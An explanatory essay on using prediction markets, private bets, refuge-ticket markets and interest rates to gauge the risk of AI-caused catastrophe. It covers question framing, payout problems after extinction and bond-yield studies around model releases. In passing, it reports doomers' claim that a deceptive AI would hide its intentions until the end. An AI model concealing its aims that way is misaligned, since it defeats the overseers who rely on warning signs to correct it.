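# Prediction markets on AI catastrophe and how the choice of question shapes them

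## How a prediction market works and why catastrophes strain it

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts whose payoff depends on whether a stated event happens. People trade such contracts on elections, interest rates, football matches and hurricanes, and newspapers now quote the prices as probabilities. Some people would like a similar number for the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Opinions on that risk run from a negligible chance to near certainty, and people commonly state theirs as a "p(doom)", their own probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Users of the term define it differently and lose nothing by giving a careless figure, whereas traders in a market have to agree on what they are betting on and lose money if they are wrong.

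Traders also have to be alive, with a working currency, when the contract pays. That condition is easily met for a bet on a football match, but it can't be met for a bet on human extinction. After a disaster that kills many people or destroys a lot of property, some traders can still collect, but the money may be worth more or less to them than before.

In *Idea Futures*, the economist Robin Hanson dates his version of the idea to the autumn of 1988 and notes that others had published similar ones earlier. The first general web market opened in the autumn of 1994. It used play money, a site currency with little or no cash value, and let users write their own questions. It took the name Foresight Exchange two years later, according to the Times of India (1998).

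### One trade in dollars

An event contract pays a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Such contracts already exist for natural disasters. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* mentions one on whether a Category 5 hurricane will make landfall in the United States before 2027. Suppose that contract trades at 10 cents (an invented price). Ana thinks the chance is 15% and buys 100 contracts for $10. Ben thinks it is 5% and takes the other side for $90. The exchange holds the $100 and pays it all to whoever wins, so it takes no risk. Ana gains $90 if the hurricane comes, and Ben gains $10 if it doesn't. By their own estimates, each expects to gain $5 on average (for Ana, 15% of $90 less 85% of $10).

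Anyone who thinks the chance is above 10% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, read a price of $3.20 for a coupon worth "$10 if rain Monday" as a temporary consensus that the chance of rain was 32%. Traders set the odds on an exchange, whereas a sports-betting company sets and adjusts them itself (Congressional Research Service, *Prediction Markets*, 2026).

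Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, described a case in which the market price exactly equals the traders' average belief. All the traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. A trader with $1,000 who believes the probability is 60% and sees a price of 50 cents buys 400 contracts, and would buy twice as many with twice the money or twice the gap between belief and price. If wealth and belief are correlated, richer traders count for more in the average. Other attitudes to risk move the price away from the average belief, though typically by less than a percentage point when beliefs are only moderately spread out. This error is largest for prices near $0 and $1. That is a problem for forecasting disasters, because contracts on unlikely events trade near $0, and a one-point error on a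 price of 2 cents is half the forecast.

Liquidity is how much people can trade without moving the price much. If Ana's $10 order were enough to push the hurricane contract from 10 cents to 20, the price would mostly reflect whether Ana happened to trade. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe how markets with few traders stay that way. People stay away because few others are there, and posting an offer gives away information with little chance of a trade in return. The magazine Asterisk (2026) gives the example of Kalshi, a US exchange that in 2021 listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 numbers, which drew about $8,000 of trading each. One contract, on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in a week of late December, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved "yes". A single miss at 3% proves little, but there were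 several big misses.

More money only partly solves the problem. The same analysis of Kalshi and its largely offshore rival Polymarket found that heavier trading was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but it found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Much of the money also goes to sports, rather than where a policymaker would want it. Trading on exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The Congressional Research Service put sports at roughly 87% of Kalshi's volume over the year to February 2026.

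### The small print

Traders bet on a question's resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether it ends as yes or no, and not on its headline. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2026) collects disputes over these rules. On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and traders who had bet on an American invasion expected to be paid. But Polymarket's rules defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the contract resolved "no". On Kalshi a staff member decides how a question resolves, while on Polymarket holders of a cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. Alexander thinks that all but one of the disputes he lists were honest ambiguities, and that better drafting could not remove them all, which seems right. A price of 10 cents on "invasion" therefore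 means, at best, a 10% chance that the people who decide will judge the rules' definition to have been met.

### Markets, surveys and scored forecasts

A survey asks people directly, either for a probability or only for which outcome they think is more likely, and readers easily confuse the two. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that on the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while in polls about 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. These figures are compatible, because if every voter had believed that Bush had a 55% chance, the contract would still have cost 55 cents and 100% of people polled would have picked Bush as the more likely winner.

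Surveys about AI usually ask for probabilities, and the researcher then reports a median or a mean. Respondents lose no money by answering carelessly. But they also need no money or account to take part, and a respondent who expects extinction can say so without worrying about how they would collect a payout.

Scored forecasting sites fall between the two. On Metaculus, the best known, people submit probabilities without trading, and the site scores each forecast once the question resolves, building a record of accuracy over many questions. Wealthier forecasters get no extra weight. Forecasters risk their reputation, which, like money, would be worthless if nobody survived.

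### Five choices in a question about AI harm

Anyone who writes a market or survey question about AI and catastrophe makes at least five choices, which together make up the question framing.

| Choice | One question | A contrasting question |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Will AI, before 2100, kill at least 10% of the world's people within five years? |
| Deadline | Will AI cause human extinction by 2030? | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? |
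| What counts as caused by AI | By 2030, will an AI system acting against its operators' wishes kill at least 100 people? | By 2030, will any accident or attack in which an AI system played a part kill at least 100 people? |
| Unit of harm | By 2030, will a single AI incident kill at least 100 people? | By 2030, will a single AI incident do at least $1 billion of damage? |
| Answer format | What is the chance, in per cent, that AI causes extinction by 2100? | The chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is 1 in how many? |

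Some of these choices have a predictable effect. Extinction by 2030 is also extinction by 2100, so a consistent forecaster can never give the earlier deadline a higher probability. Nor can a stricter definition of cause get a higher probability than a looser one. Questions about deaths and questions about financial losses can't be ranked this way, because a cyberattack could cause billions of dollars in losses and kill nobody. Changing the answer format doesn't change the event, so any resulting difference in the answers comes from how people respond to the format. The format can also limit which probabilities people can express. For example, a contract priced in whole cents cannot express a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

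Cause is probably the hardest of the five to define. In *The curve of AI death*, someone running markets on deaths from AI considers an engineered plague that an AI system helped to develop, and admits to being undecided about how to count it. It would be less of an AI disaster if the laboratory's staff had clearly blundered or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more of one if the AI's contribution explained how infectious and deadly the disease was. These considerations are sensible, but traders can't price them until someone turns them into a rule.

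Severity also determines whether anybody can be paid. An extinction question is one where a "yes" outcome would leave nobody to pay or collect. A large-loss question concerns harm, measured in deaths or dollars, after which money, courts and traders would still exist.

### What a dollar is worth afterwards

A contract's price equals the event's probability only under certain conditions. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists risk-neutral traders with common prior beliefs, competitive trading, no fees and enough liquidity. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assume that the event changes a trader's wealth only through the contract. That is nearly true of most people in an election but false in a catastrophe, and the resulting error in the price can be calculated.

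Suppose that all traders believe the event has probability p. Let an extra dollar be worth m1 to them if the event happens and m0 if it does not. Someone who buys a contract gains (1 − price) dollars when the event happens and loses the price when it doesn't. Weighing each dollar by what it is worth in the outcome where it is won or lost, the purchase breaks even when

p·m1·(1 − price) = (1 − p)·m0·price

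and solving for the price gives

price = p·m1 / (p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0).

Chen and Pennock state the same rule for any number of outcomes, which is to multiply each belief by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome and then scale the results to add up to one. Only the ratio of m1 to m0 matters. The table shows the price that each ratio produces from a belief of 10%, and the belief that would produce a price of 10 cents.

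| Worth of a dollar after the event, compared with otherwise | Price if traders believe 10% | Belief behind a price of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 cents | No belief fits |
| Half | about 5 cents | about 18% |
| The same | 10 cents | 10% |
| Double | about 18 cents | about 5% |

The top row is extinction. Traders who are 10% sure that everyone will die, or 60% sure, will pay nothing for a contract that pays only the dead. Hanson, in *Refuge Markets*, calls this an "obvious problem" with using speculation to forecast the end of the world. The LessWrong post *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* puts it from the seller's side: everybody can safely buy "no", because if they turn out to be wrong nobody will be around to tell them. So a price near zero on an extinction question is what one would see whether traders were calm or terrified. (Two people can get round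 this in private if the one who expects extinction takes the money now and repays it should the world survive.)

A survivable disaster can push the price up instead. People need an extra dollar more after losing a house or a job, so those at risk might pay 18 cents for a contract they think has a 10% chance of paying $1, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The extra 8 cents is a risk premium, which compensates the seller for bearing the risk and isn't part of the forecast. It should shrink if traders whom the disaster would not affect are willing to sell, since they would expect to profit at that price. Many traders would be unaffected by a hurricane in Florida, but there might be few who would be unaffected by an AI disaster that hit the whole world economy.

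Even if bettors expect to survive a catastrophe, the price may not exceed the probability they assign to it. A commenter on the LessWrong post wanted to bet on nuclear war from Australia, where they expected government to keep functioning, but was put off because the contracts pay in US dollars. Hanson wrote in 1990 that few people would bet on a nuclear war that destroys most of civilisation, even though many would like the insurance, because they could not trust the banks to last. He added that few would bet on technology making everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it would. Ruin and abundance both make m1 small in the formula. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox applies the point to advanced AI in general, writing that in the futures people most want to bet on, the bettors and the currency "may be missing or altered beyond recognition".

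Nobody can recover traders' beliefs from the price alone. *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013) notes that many combinations of what a trader believes and how much they value money would explain the same trades equally well. Other factors also move prices, including the interest that traders forgo on locked-up stakes, which *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) models as a discount, and longshot bias, the tendency of unlikely outcomes to trade above their true frequency.

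Extinction risk can also affect the price of a contract on a different event. Suppose traders see a 10% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people, and think one such disaster in five would go on to kill everybody before the contract paid. The contract would then pay a living person in only four-fifths of the cases where it should. If nothing else changed what money is worth, its price would be about 8.2 cents instead of 10. A contract on an event that made extinction less likely would trade slightly too high. The LessWrong post gives the example of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025, which would have slowed AI down by cutting off most of the world's advanced chips. Assuming a 3% chance of extinction within the year, the author calculates that a contract otherwise worth 9 cents should cost 9.27 cents, and calls the result "pretty lame". The distortion grows with the chance of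 extinction before the contract settles, so it is larger for contracts that run for decades.

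## Bets on extinction that settle before it

Two people who disagree about extinction can bet on it by exchanging money beforehand. The one who expects the world to survive pays the other now, and the other repays a larger sum later if the world survives. Someone who fears extinction can also buy an asset whose price should rise as other people become afraid, then sell it before extinction happens. Economists have proposed places in shelters, stock options and government bonds for this purpose.

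### The optimist pays first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will soon end the world. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI outside human control) does not end the world before 1 January 2030 GMT.

Under the terms Yudkowsky wrote, the world has not ended while any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface. If either man dies, his side of the bet passes to his heirs, although Yudkowsky's heir owes nothing unless the inheritance exceeds $200. A commenter on Fox's essay pointed out that without such a clause, a private bet on extinction is partly a bet on the bettors' own deaths. The terms also say that Caplan wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI that they control. He would happily have offered the same odds on the world ending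 from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

Nobody else took the offer for nine years. Caplan (2026) then announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colburn had accepted $250 against $500, again adjusted for inflation and with the same deadline.

How pessimistic does the borrower have to be for this to make sense? Let A be the sum received now, R the sum repaid after T years in today's purchasing power, and r the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Let p be the chance that the world ends before the deadline. A certain repayment of R would cost R/(1+r)^T today, because that much money, saved at rate r, grows to R. The borrower repays only if the world survives, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·R/(1+r)^T. The bet breaks even when this equals A, which gives

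p = 1 − A(1+r)^T / R.

Caplan had announced the Colburn bet by early June 2026 and put the deadline "less than 4 years" away, so T is between about 3.6 and 4 years.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet (T about 13) | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | about 35% | about 46% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38–39% |

The 2026 bet's implied chance of doom reaches zero only at a real interest rate of 19–21%. Both borrowers repay double, but Colburn has much less time to be right. At 2% interest, the 2017 bet breaks even for someone who sees a steady 3% chance of doom per year, and the 2026 bet for someone who sees roughly 15% per year. Caplan thinks the new bet is much better for him than the old one, but says people who fear AI ought to think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

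Yudkowsky's bet would normally imply that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%, but he wrote that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part. He explained in the comments that he had lost two multi-thousand-dollar bets in 2016, one of them against the Go program AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning his. So he asked Caplan to bet on the survival of the world, hoping to exploit Caplan's luck. Because Yudkowsky plainly wants to lose, we can't infer his beliefs from the bet in the usual way.

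A commenter under the same announcement described a bet with longer odds. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the chance of that outcome is below 1%. These terms would suggest a much more extreme belief than the terms of Caplan's bet do, but $10 is too little to make anybody think hard about the odds.

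### What the loan's interest rate contains

The economist Scott Sumner commented under Caplan's announcement that the bet looked like an ordinary loan, since the end of the world would also cancel a mortgage. He was largely right, because Caplan lent $100 for 13 years at a real rate of about 5.5% and said it was primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

The interest rate on such a loan combines the risk of extinction with other risks of not being repaid. Suppose Caplan sees a 10% chance of never getting his $200. His expected repayment is then $180, and his expected return falls from 5.5% to 4.6% a year. This calculation is the same whether the 10% is the chance of extinction, bankruptcy or Yudkowsky forgetting the bet. One commenter thought the most likely problem was that one or both sides would forget the bet or not bother to settle it in 2030. Another suspected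 that Yudkowsky's credit risk was related to his devotion to the idea of AI doom, since someone who expects the world to end has less reason to keep money for afterwards.

People may also take these bets because they need cash. Someone paying a real 20% on a credit card would gain by borrowing on Caplan's 2017 terms to clear the card, even if they thought AI was harmless. So an outsider who sees only a loan at 5.5% cannot tell whether the borrower fears AI or needs the money.

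The bet may also be of little use to someone who expects the world to end. An extra $250 would do little to improve their last years, and a careful borrower would gain even less. To be sure of having $500 in four years at 2% interest, Colburn would have to set aside about $462 today, which is $212 more than Caplan paid. If the world then ended, Colburn would have had less to spend before the end than without the bet. The bet therefore helps a pessimist only if they spend the money and repay it from later earnings, which should worry a lender. That worry is small when the bet is for a few hundred dollars and both people have reputations to protect, but it would be large for a sum that could change how someone spent their final years.

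Caplan answers that people who expect extinction should want the money anyway. The pessimist gets extra money to spend before the end, and the optimist is repaid with a profit if the world survives. He argues that anyone who took doom seriously would borrow massively to enjoy the time left, and says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be doing so.

This argument has some force against a person who is 90% sure that the world will end by 2030. It is much weaker against most people who worry about AI, because Caplan's price is high. At 2% interest over four years, someone who puts the chance of doom by the deadline at 10% should agree to repay up to about $300 for $250 now, and someone at 20% should agree to about $338. Caplan wants $500, so both should turn him down, as should someone who is certain of extinction but expects it in 2045. People also can't borrow without limit just because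 they believe the world will end, since banks want collateral or a steady income, and a borrower who turns out to be wrong still has the debts.

Sumner suggested a better defence of the bet, as a way to put two prominent intellectuals on record with a prediction that other people will notice. If that is the purpose, the trivial $100 stake hardly matters. But the terms are then a poor source for a probability, because two people agreed on a round number and nobody else could trade against them.

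### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson's proposal, which would let many people trade, grew out of his work on surviving disasters. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a chapter for a book on global risks, Hanson (2007) assumed that about a hundred people living close together could restart humanity. He argued that if some people are much better placed than others to survive a disaster, a few hidden, well-stocked refuges might keep a near-extinction from becoming a complete one. He suggested staffing them with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since a hundred survivors could not run an industrial economy.

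The chapter has no market in it. Hanson added that in a conference talk, which he summarised in *Refuge Markets*, and admitted that it would sound sillier still. He wanted something that speculators could trade now and that would stay valuable until as near the end as possible. A place in a shelter seemed to qualify. He set out a fuller design in Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, which works like this:

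1. A sponsor builds an underground refuge near a transport hub, with a "resort" next to it or on top, which is really a cheap hotel. The two are about equally comfortable, but only the refuge protects anybody. Hanson's example is a $2 million shelter that can keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.
2. The sponsor sells tickets for places in the refuge and in the hotel on particular future dates, and buyers can resell them.
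3. On the date, ticket holders turn up at the hotel, and staff take those with refuge tickets down to the shelter. If a serious disaster begins, resident experts seal the door with whoever is inside.
4. A subsidised market maker, a trader who always quotes a price, swaps refuge tickets for hotel tickets. The number of hotel tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket is the disaster indicator.

Comparing the prices of the two tickets helps separate fear of a disaster from other causes of price changes. A local boom or a change in interest rates should change both prices by roughly the same proportion, so their ratio should barely move, whereas fear of a disaster should raise only the price of the refuge ticket.

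In an example with invented numbers, a week in the hotel costs $500 and the chance of a deadly disaster that week is 1 in 10,000. A place in the refuge would halve the occupant's risk of dying in the disaster. Buyers would pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so they will pay $250 to halve it. The refuge ticket then costs $750, or 1.5 hotel tickets. If a crisis triples the chance of disaster, the protection becomes worth $750, the refuge ticket rises to $1,250, and the ratio rises to 2.5. Someone who foresaw the crisis and bought early can sell at a $500 profit before any disaster happens, while money is still useful. Speculators therefore have a reason to look for bad news and trade on it early, so the price carries information even if nobody ever uses the refuge.

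Hanson also wanted tickets that are valid only under some condition, for example if the United States and Russia have just broken off diplomatic relations. A higher ratio for those tickets than for ordinary ones would suggest that traders expect the break to make disaster more likely. Governments could compare policies in the same way. In Hanson's example, one set of tickets is valid if a geo-engineering programme goes ahead and another if it does not.

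Turning the ratio into a probability is harder. In the example, it took two extra numbers, the protection the refuge gives and the price people put on their own survival. The second is odd here because the buyer has to imagine being one of the few people left. A commenter told Hanson that the ticket is an option on the world ending "plus a lot of other stuff", and that nobody can separate out all the rest. Changes in the ratio are easier to interpret than its level.

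One reader of the first post expected the people in power to confiscate the tickets. Hanson replied in the later post that prices would be useful as long as there was a substantial chance that the refuge would honour the tickets. Comparisons between policies would go wrong only if the choice of policy affected that chance, and he couldn't see many policies that would. In case some holders didn't arrive in time, he would sell several tickets for each place, with different levels of priority.

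The scheme is poorly suited to AI, though. Fox pointed out that refuge tickets matter only if shelters help and there is time to reach one. People in a shelter with four years of food might outlast an engineered plague, but the shelter would do little against an AI system that set out to kill every human and could keep looking for four years. Traders who most feared that kind of AI would have no reason to buy a ticket, so the ratio would not reflect their fear. An ordinary refuge ticket also covers nuclear war and natural pandemics, so a rise in its price would not by itself show that traders saw more risk from AI.

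The essay *futarchy xrisks and near misses* raises a different worry, that people are irrational about extinction risks and that a market can do little to correct them. This seems right for the rarest disasters. Someone who overpays for places in a shelter loses a little every year, but one year without a disaster doesn't show that they were wrong.

### Shorting the market

Believers could instead use existing financial markets, as the economist Tyler Cowen has pressed them to do for years. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he argued that people who expect a catastrophe should short the market, betting that prices will fall, and profit from the signs of trouble that come first. Several of them had insisted to him at a conference that there would be no signs, because a deceptive AI would hide its intentions until the end. Cowen replied that they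 were in effect predicting that nothing in the coming years would persuade even a few more investors of their view, which he took as a sign of a weak argument.

In August 2026 Cowen made the challenge more concrete. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts and keeping the rest of one's savings in shares. A put is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. It is "out of the money" when that price is below today's, so it is cheap but pays only after a large fall. Cowen thinks most of the bad scenarios pass through a stage when the puts would pay. If the fears prove mistaken, the buyer loses some insurance premiums. He suspects that so few people do this because, deep down, they don't expect things to be that bad.

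Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously. Shorting would therefore be a terrible idea in the likely case and pointless in the unlikely case where AI kills everyone. The newsletter Slow Boring reported that the investment advice its author gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or options that pay if the stock market soars. This is consistent with their worry, since they expect AI to become very powerful before it becomes deadly. But as Strange Loop Canon observed, buying Nvidia is a bet only on AI becoming big, not on it becoming deadly.

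The same essay explains why the deadly part is hard to bet on. Prices can rise for years before they fall, and a short seller may be ruined while waiting. A rich pessimist could ask a bank to design a product, such as a swap that takes regular premiums and pays out after a defined AI disaster, but it would be expensive. Someone who expects a sudden end and can't say when has very little to buy. The essay's author was at first sceptical of people who said they had no bet to make, but ended up agreeing with some of them.

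Suppose that $10,000 of puts would pay $200,000 in a crash (again an invented figure). A buyer who sees a 5% chance of a crash each year would expect to break even. Someone else might give a 30% chance of extinction by 2040 but think that only one in ten of the paths to extinction includes a crash while exchanges are still paying out. AI doom then adds 3% over about 13 years, or roughly 0.2% a year, to the ordinary chance of a crash that the price of the puts already covers. So a person can be very worried about extinction and still refuse to buy. Cowen's challenge does work against people who predict years of escalating AI disasters before the final one, because they expect the puts to pay at a time when they would badly need the money.

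His point about persuasion also has a gap. If a large investor did come round to a 30% chance of extinction, they would have no reason to swap between shares, bonds and cash, since all would be worthless afterwards, but they would have a reason to save less and spend more. Interest rates depend on how much people save, so they are the natural place to look for signs that fear of extinction is spreading among investors.

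### Extinction and the interest rate

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops this idea by treating the whole bond market, in effect, as a large version of Caplan's loan. People who expect to be dead in ten years have no reason to save for then, so lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher rates. People who expect AI to make them far richer by then also have little reason to save, because they will hardly need the money. Either belief should push real interest rates up.

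The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how much people dislike having their consumption vary over time. The rate at which people discount the future is ρ, which includes the chance of dying. A 2% yearly chance of extinction therefore adds about two percentage points to r. In an essay version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% a year then implies a real rate of 3%, and "explosive" growth of 30% implies 31%. Real rates in their data never rose above 5%.

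Actual rates were far below such figures. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. The authors concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or investors are badly mistaken. If investors are mistaken, they estimated, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. Rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in 2026, when Halperin discussed why in a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

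The evidence for the growth half of the theory is fairly good. Earlier researchers mostly had to guess at expected inflation to work out real rates. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, which show real rates directly, from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher rates went with faster economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These data go back only to between 1985 and 1999, depending on the country, and the periods overlap, so the charts contain fewer independent observations than data points. But professional forecasts covering 89 countries gave similar results after Chow and colleagues adjusted for the risk of government default.

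They found essentially no direct evidence for the extinction half, since nobody has a record of how extinction risk has changed over time, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. However, they concern a known disease in one's own body, and an argument about AI may not change people's behaviour in the same way. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 20% also sees an 80% chance of survival, and may prefer to plan for that.

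### Why doom and boom look the same

Even if investors behave as the theory assumes, nobody can infer their beliefs from the interest rate. The price of a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in ten years depends partly on what a dollar is worth in each outcome, as with the event contracts described earlier. A dollar is worth nothing after extinction or in a world where everyone already has all they want, so a given chance of either outcome has the same effect on the bond's price.

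A disaster that people survive has the opposite effect, because those who expect it save for when they will need money more, which pushes interest rates down. The examples in the table start from a real rate of 2% and assume that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much.

| What investors expect over the next ten years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2.0% |
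| 10% chance of extinction | 3.1% |
| 10% chance of total abundance | 3.1% |
| 10% chance of a disaster that halves consumption | 1.0% |
| 10% chance of extinction and 10% chance of the halving | 2.0% |

In the last row, investors expect a one-in-five chance of something terrible, yet the interest rate is the same as if they expected nothing at all. So low rates are good evidence that investors don't foresee 30% growth within a few years, since its effect on rates would outweigh everything else, but weak evidence about a 10% chance of extinction. Many other things also move rates by a point or so. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) mention one Federal Reserve governor's claim that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was strongly lowering the underlying rate.

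Comparing the prices of two assets doesn't reveal the chance of extinction either. If extinction would make both worthless, a higher chance of it lowers both prices without changing their ratio.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a wager that deliberately combines economic boom and collapse. Karnofsky, the co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects AI to change the world economy drastically but is undecided about the direction. He wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. If a dollar were worth the same in every outcome, Karnofsky would break even if the combined probability of boom and collapse were one in six. Extinction would cancel the payment, since the stakes are void if either man dies before the bet resolves.

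### Bond yields around new AI models

The level of interest rates reflects everything in the economy, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates move when news about AI arrives. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured the change in US government bond yields (the interest rates buyers earn) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. They also tried a window of 15 days on each side.

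Yields fell after new models were released. At some maturities, the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted for about six weeks. One would expect yields to rise if each new model had made investors more confident of explosive growth or more afraid of extinction.

With only 30 events, chance is a serious worry. The paper checks how often equally large movements occurred around random dates, using 5,000 sets with the same number of dates in each year as the real releases. In the shorter window, the result was significant after a correction for having tested many types of bond (p = 0.039, meaning that movements this large would turn up about 4% of the time if releases had no effect). In the longer window it was not (p = 0.13). A second test, which kept the real release dates and shifted the bond data backwards and forwards in time, gave weaker results (p = 0.08 in the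 shorter window and 0.15 in the longer one).

They then split the releases by whether forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their median date for the arrival of general AI closer around the release (17 releases) or further away (13). The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 "faster" releases, where the corrected result was significant in both windows on the random-date test (p = 0.007 and 0.04). Yields did not change significantly around the "slower" releases. Dropping any one release made little difference, though dropping certain pairs or trios removed the statistical significance. The pattern makes coincidence less likely, because random noise in the bond market would not be expected to follow the Metaculus forecasts.

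In the simplest model, the results imply that the average release lowered investors' forecast of consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, doom or boom, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. The second figure is very hard to believe, because investors would have to have put the yearly chance of doom or boom at nearly 3% or higher when ChatGPT came out, then steadily lowered their estimate as AI improved. The paper calls the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

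They also checked whether changing beliefs about doom or boom could fully explain the movements in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds would both be worthless after either outcome, so a change in those beliefs alone should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for bonds of about nine years and longer, so something else also affected prices, perhaps lower expectations of inflation.

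Other economists have since offered reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca that models an economy in which people own different assets. When AI can do most human work in this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this could happen because AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds gain little or see their wages lose value. If that is right, the link between explosive growth and high interest rates is much less reliable than Chow and colleagues supposed.

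In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig and his coauthors, Kung and Paron, look at the government's finances instead. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which makes US government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully priced this in, cut yields by about 0.7 percentage points. On this account, falling yields are a sign of optimism about AI. But if US debt were becoming safer, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen around the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of such falls.

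The basic finding may not be secure either. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren repeated an earlier version of the analysis and added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical open release. When open and closed releases were combined, the cumulative effect was much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi report that their own results hardly change when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two companies whose main models were open-weight in this period, so the disagreement is unresolved. They also accept that their data cannot show which explanation of the falling yields is right.

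## Extinction questions on Manifold and Metaculus

Manifold and Metaculus let anyone forecast whether humanity will go extinct. On Manifold, users write their own questions and bet on the answers with mana, a play currency that they cannot withdraw as cash, according to the research group AI Impacts. Metaculus scores forecasts instead. Well over a thousand people have answered extinction questions on the two sites, even though neither site can reward someone for correctly predicting extinction.

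The main Manifold market is "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100". By June 2026 it had 814 traders and 4.2 million mana of trading, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page on a site that tracks prediction markets. James Dillard, who created the market, has written dozens of other questions. The busiest of those, on the 2026 basketball championship, had about a twentieth of the volume.

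*Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which the user jzima posted on Metaculus in November 2017, covers extinction from any cause. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which lbiii posted in August 2024, is closer to Dillard's market. It counts only events that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in the preceding year. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) has separate questions on how likely a global catastrophe is, whether AI would be the main cause, and how many people an AI catastrophe would kill. It defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10% in the world's population within five years.

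| Question (deadline 2100) | Site | Value | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI wipe out humanity? | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| Will humans go extinct, from any cause? | Metaculus | 1% | about 1,800 | October 2025 |
| Will AI cut the population below 5,000? | Metaculus | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Will there be a global catastrophe, from any cause? | Metaculus | 33% | 413 | October 2025 |
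| If there is one, will AI be the main cause? | Metaculus | 28% | 432 | October 2025 |
| If AI causes one, will it kill at least 95% of people? | Metaculus | 25% | 299 | October 2025 |

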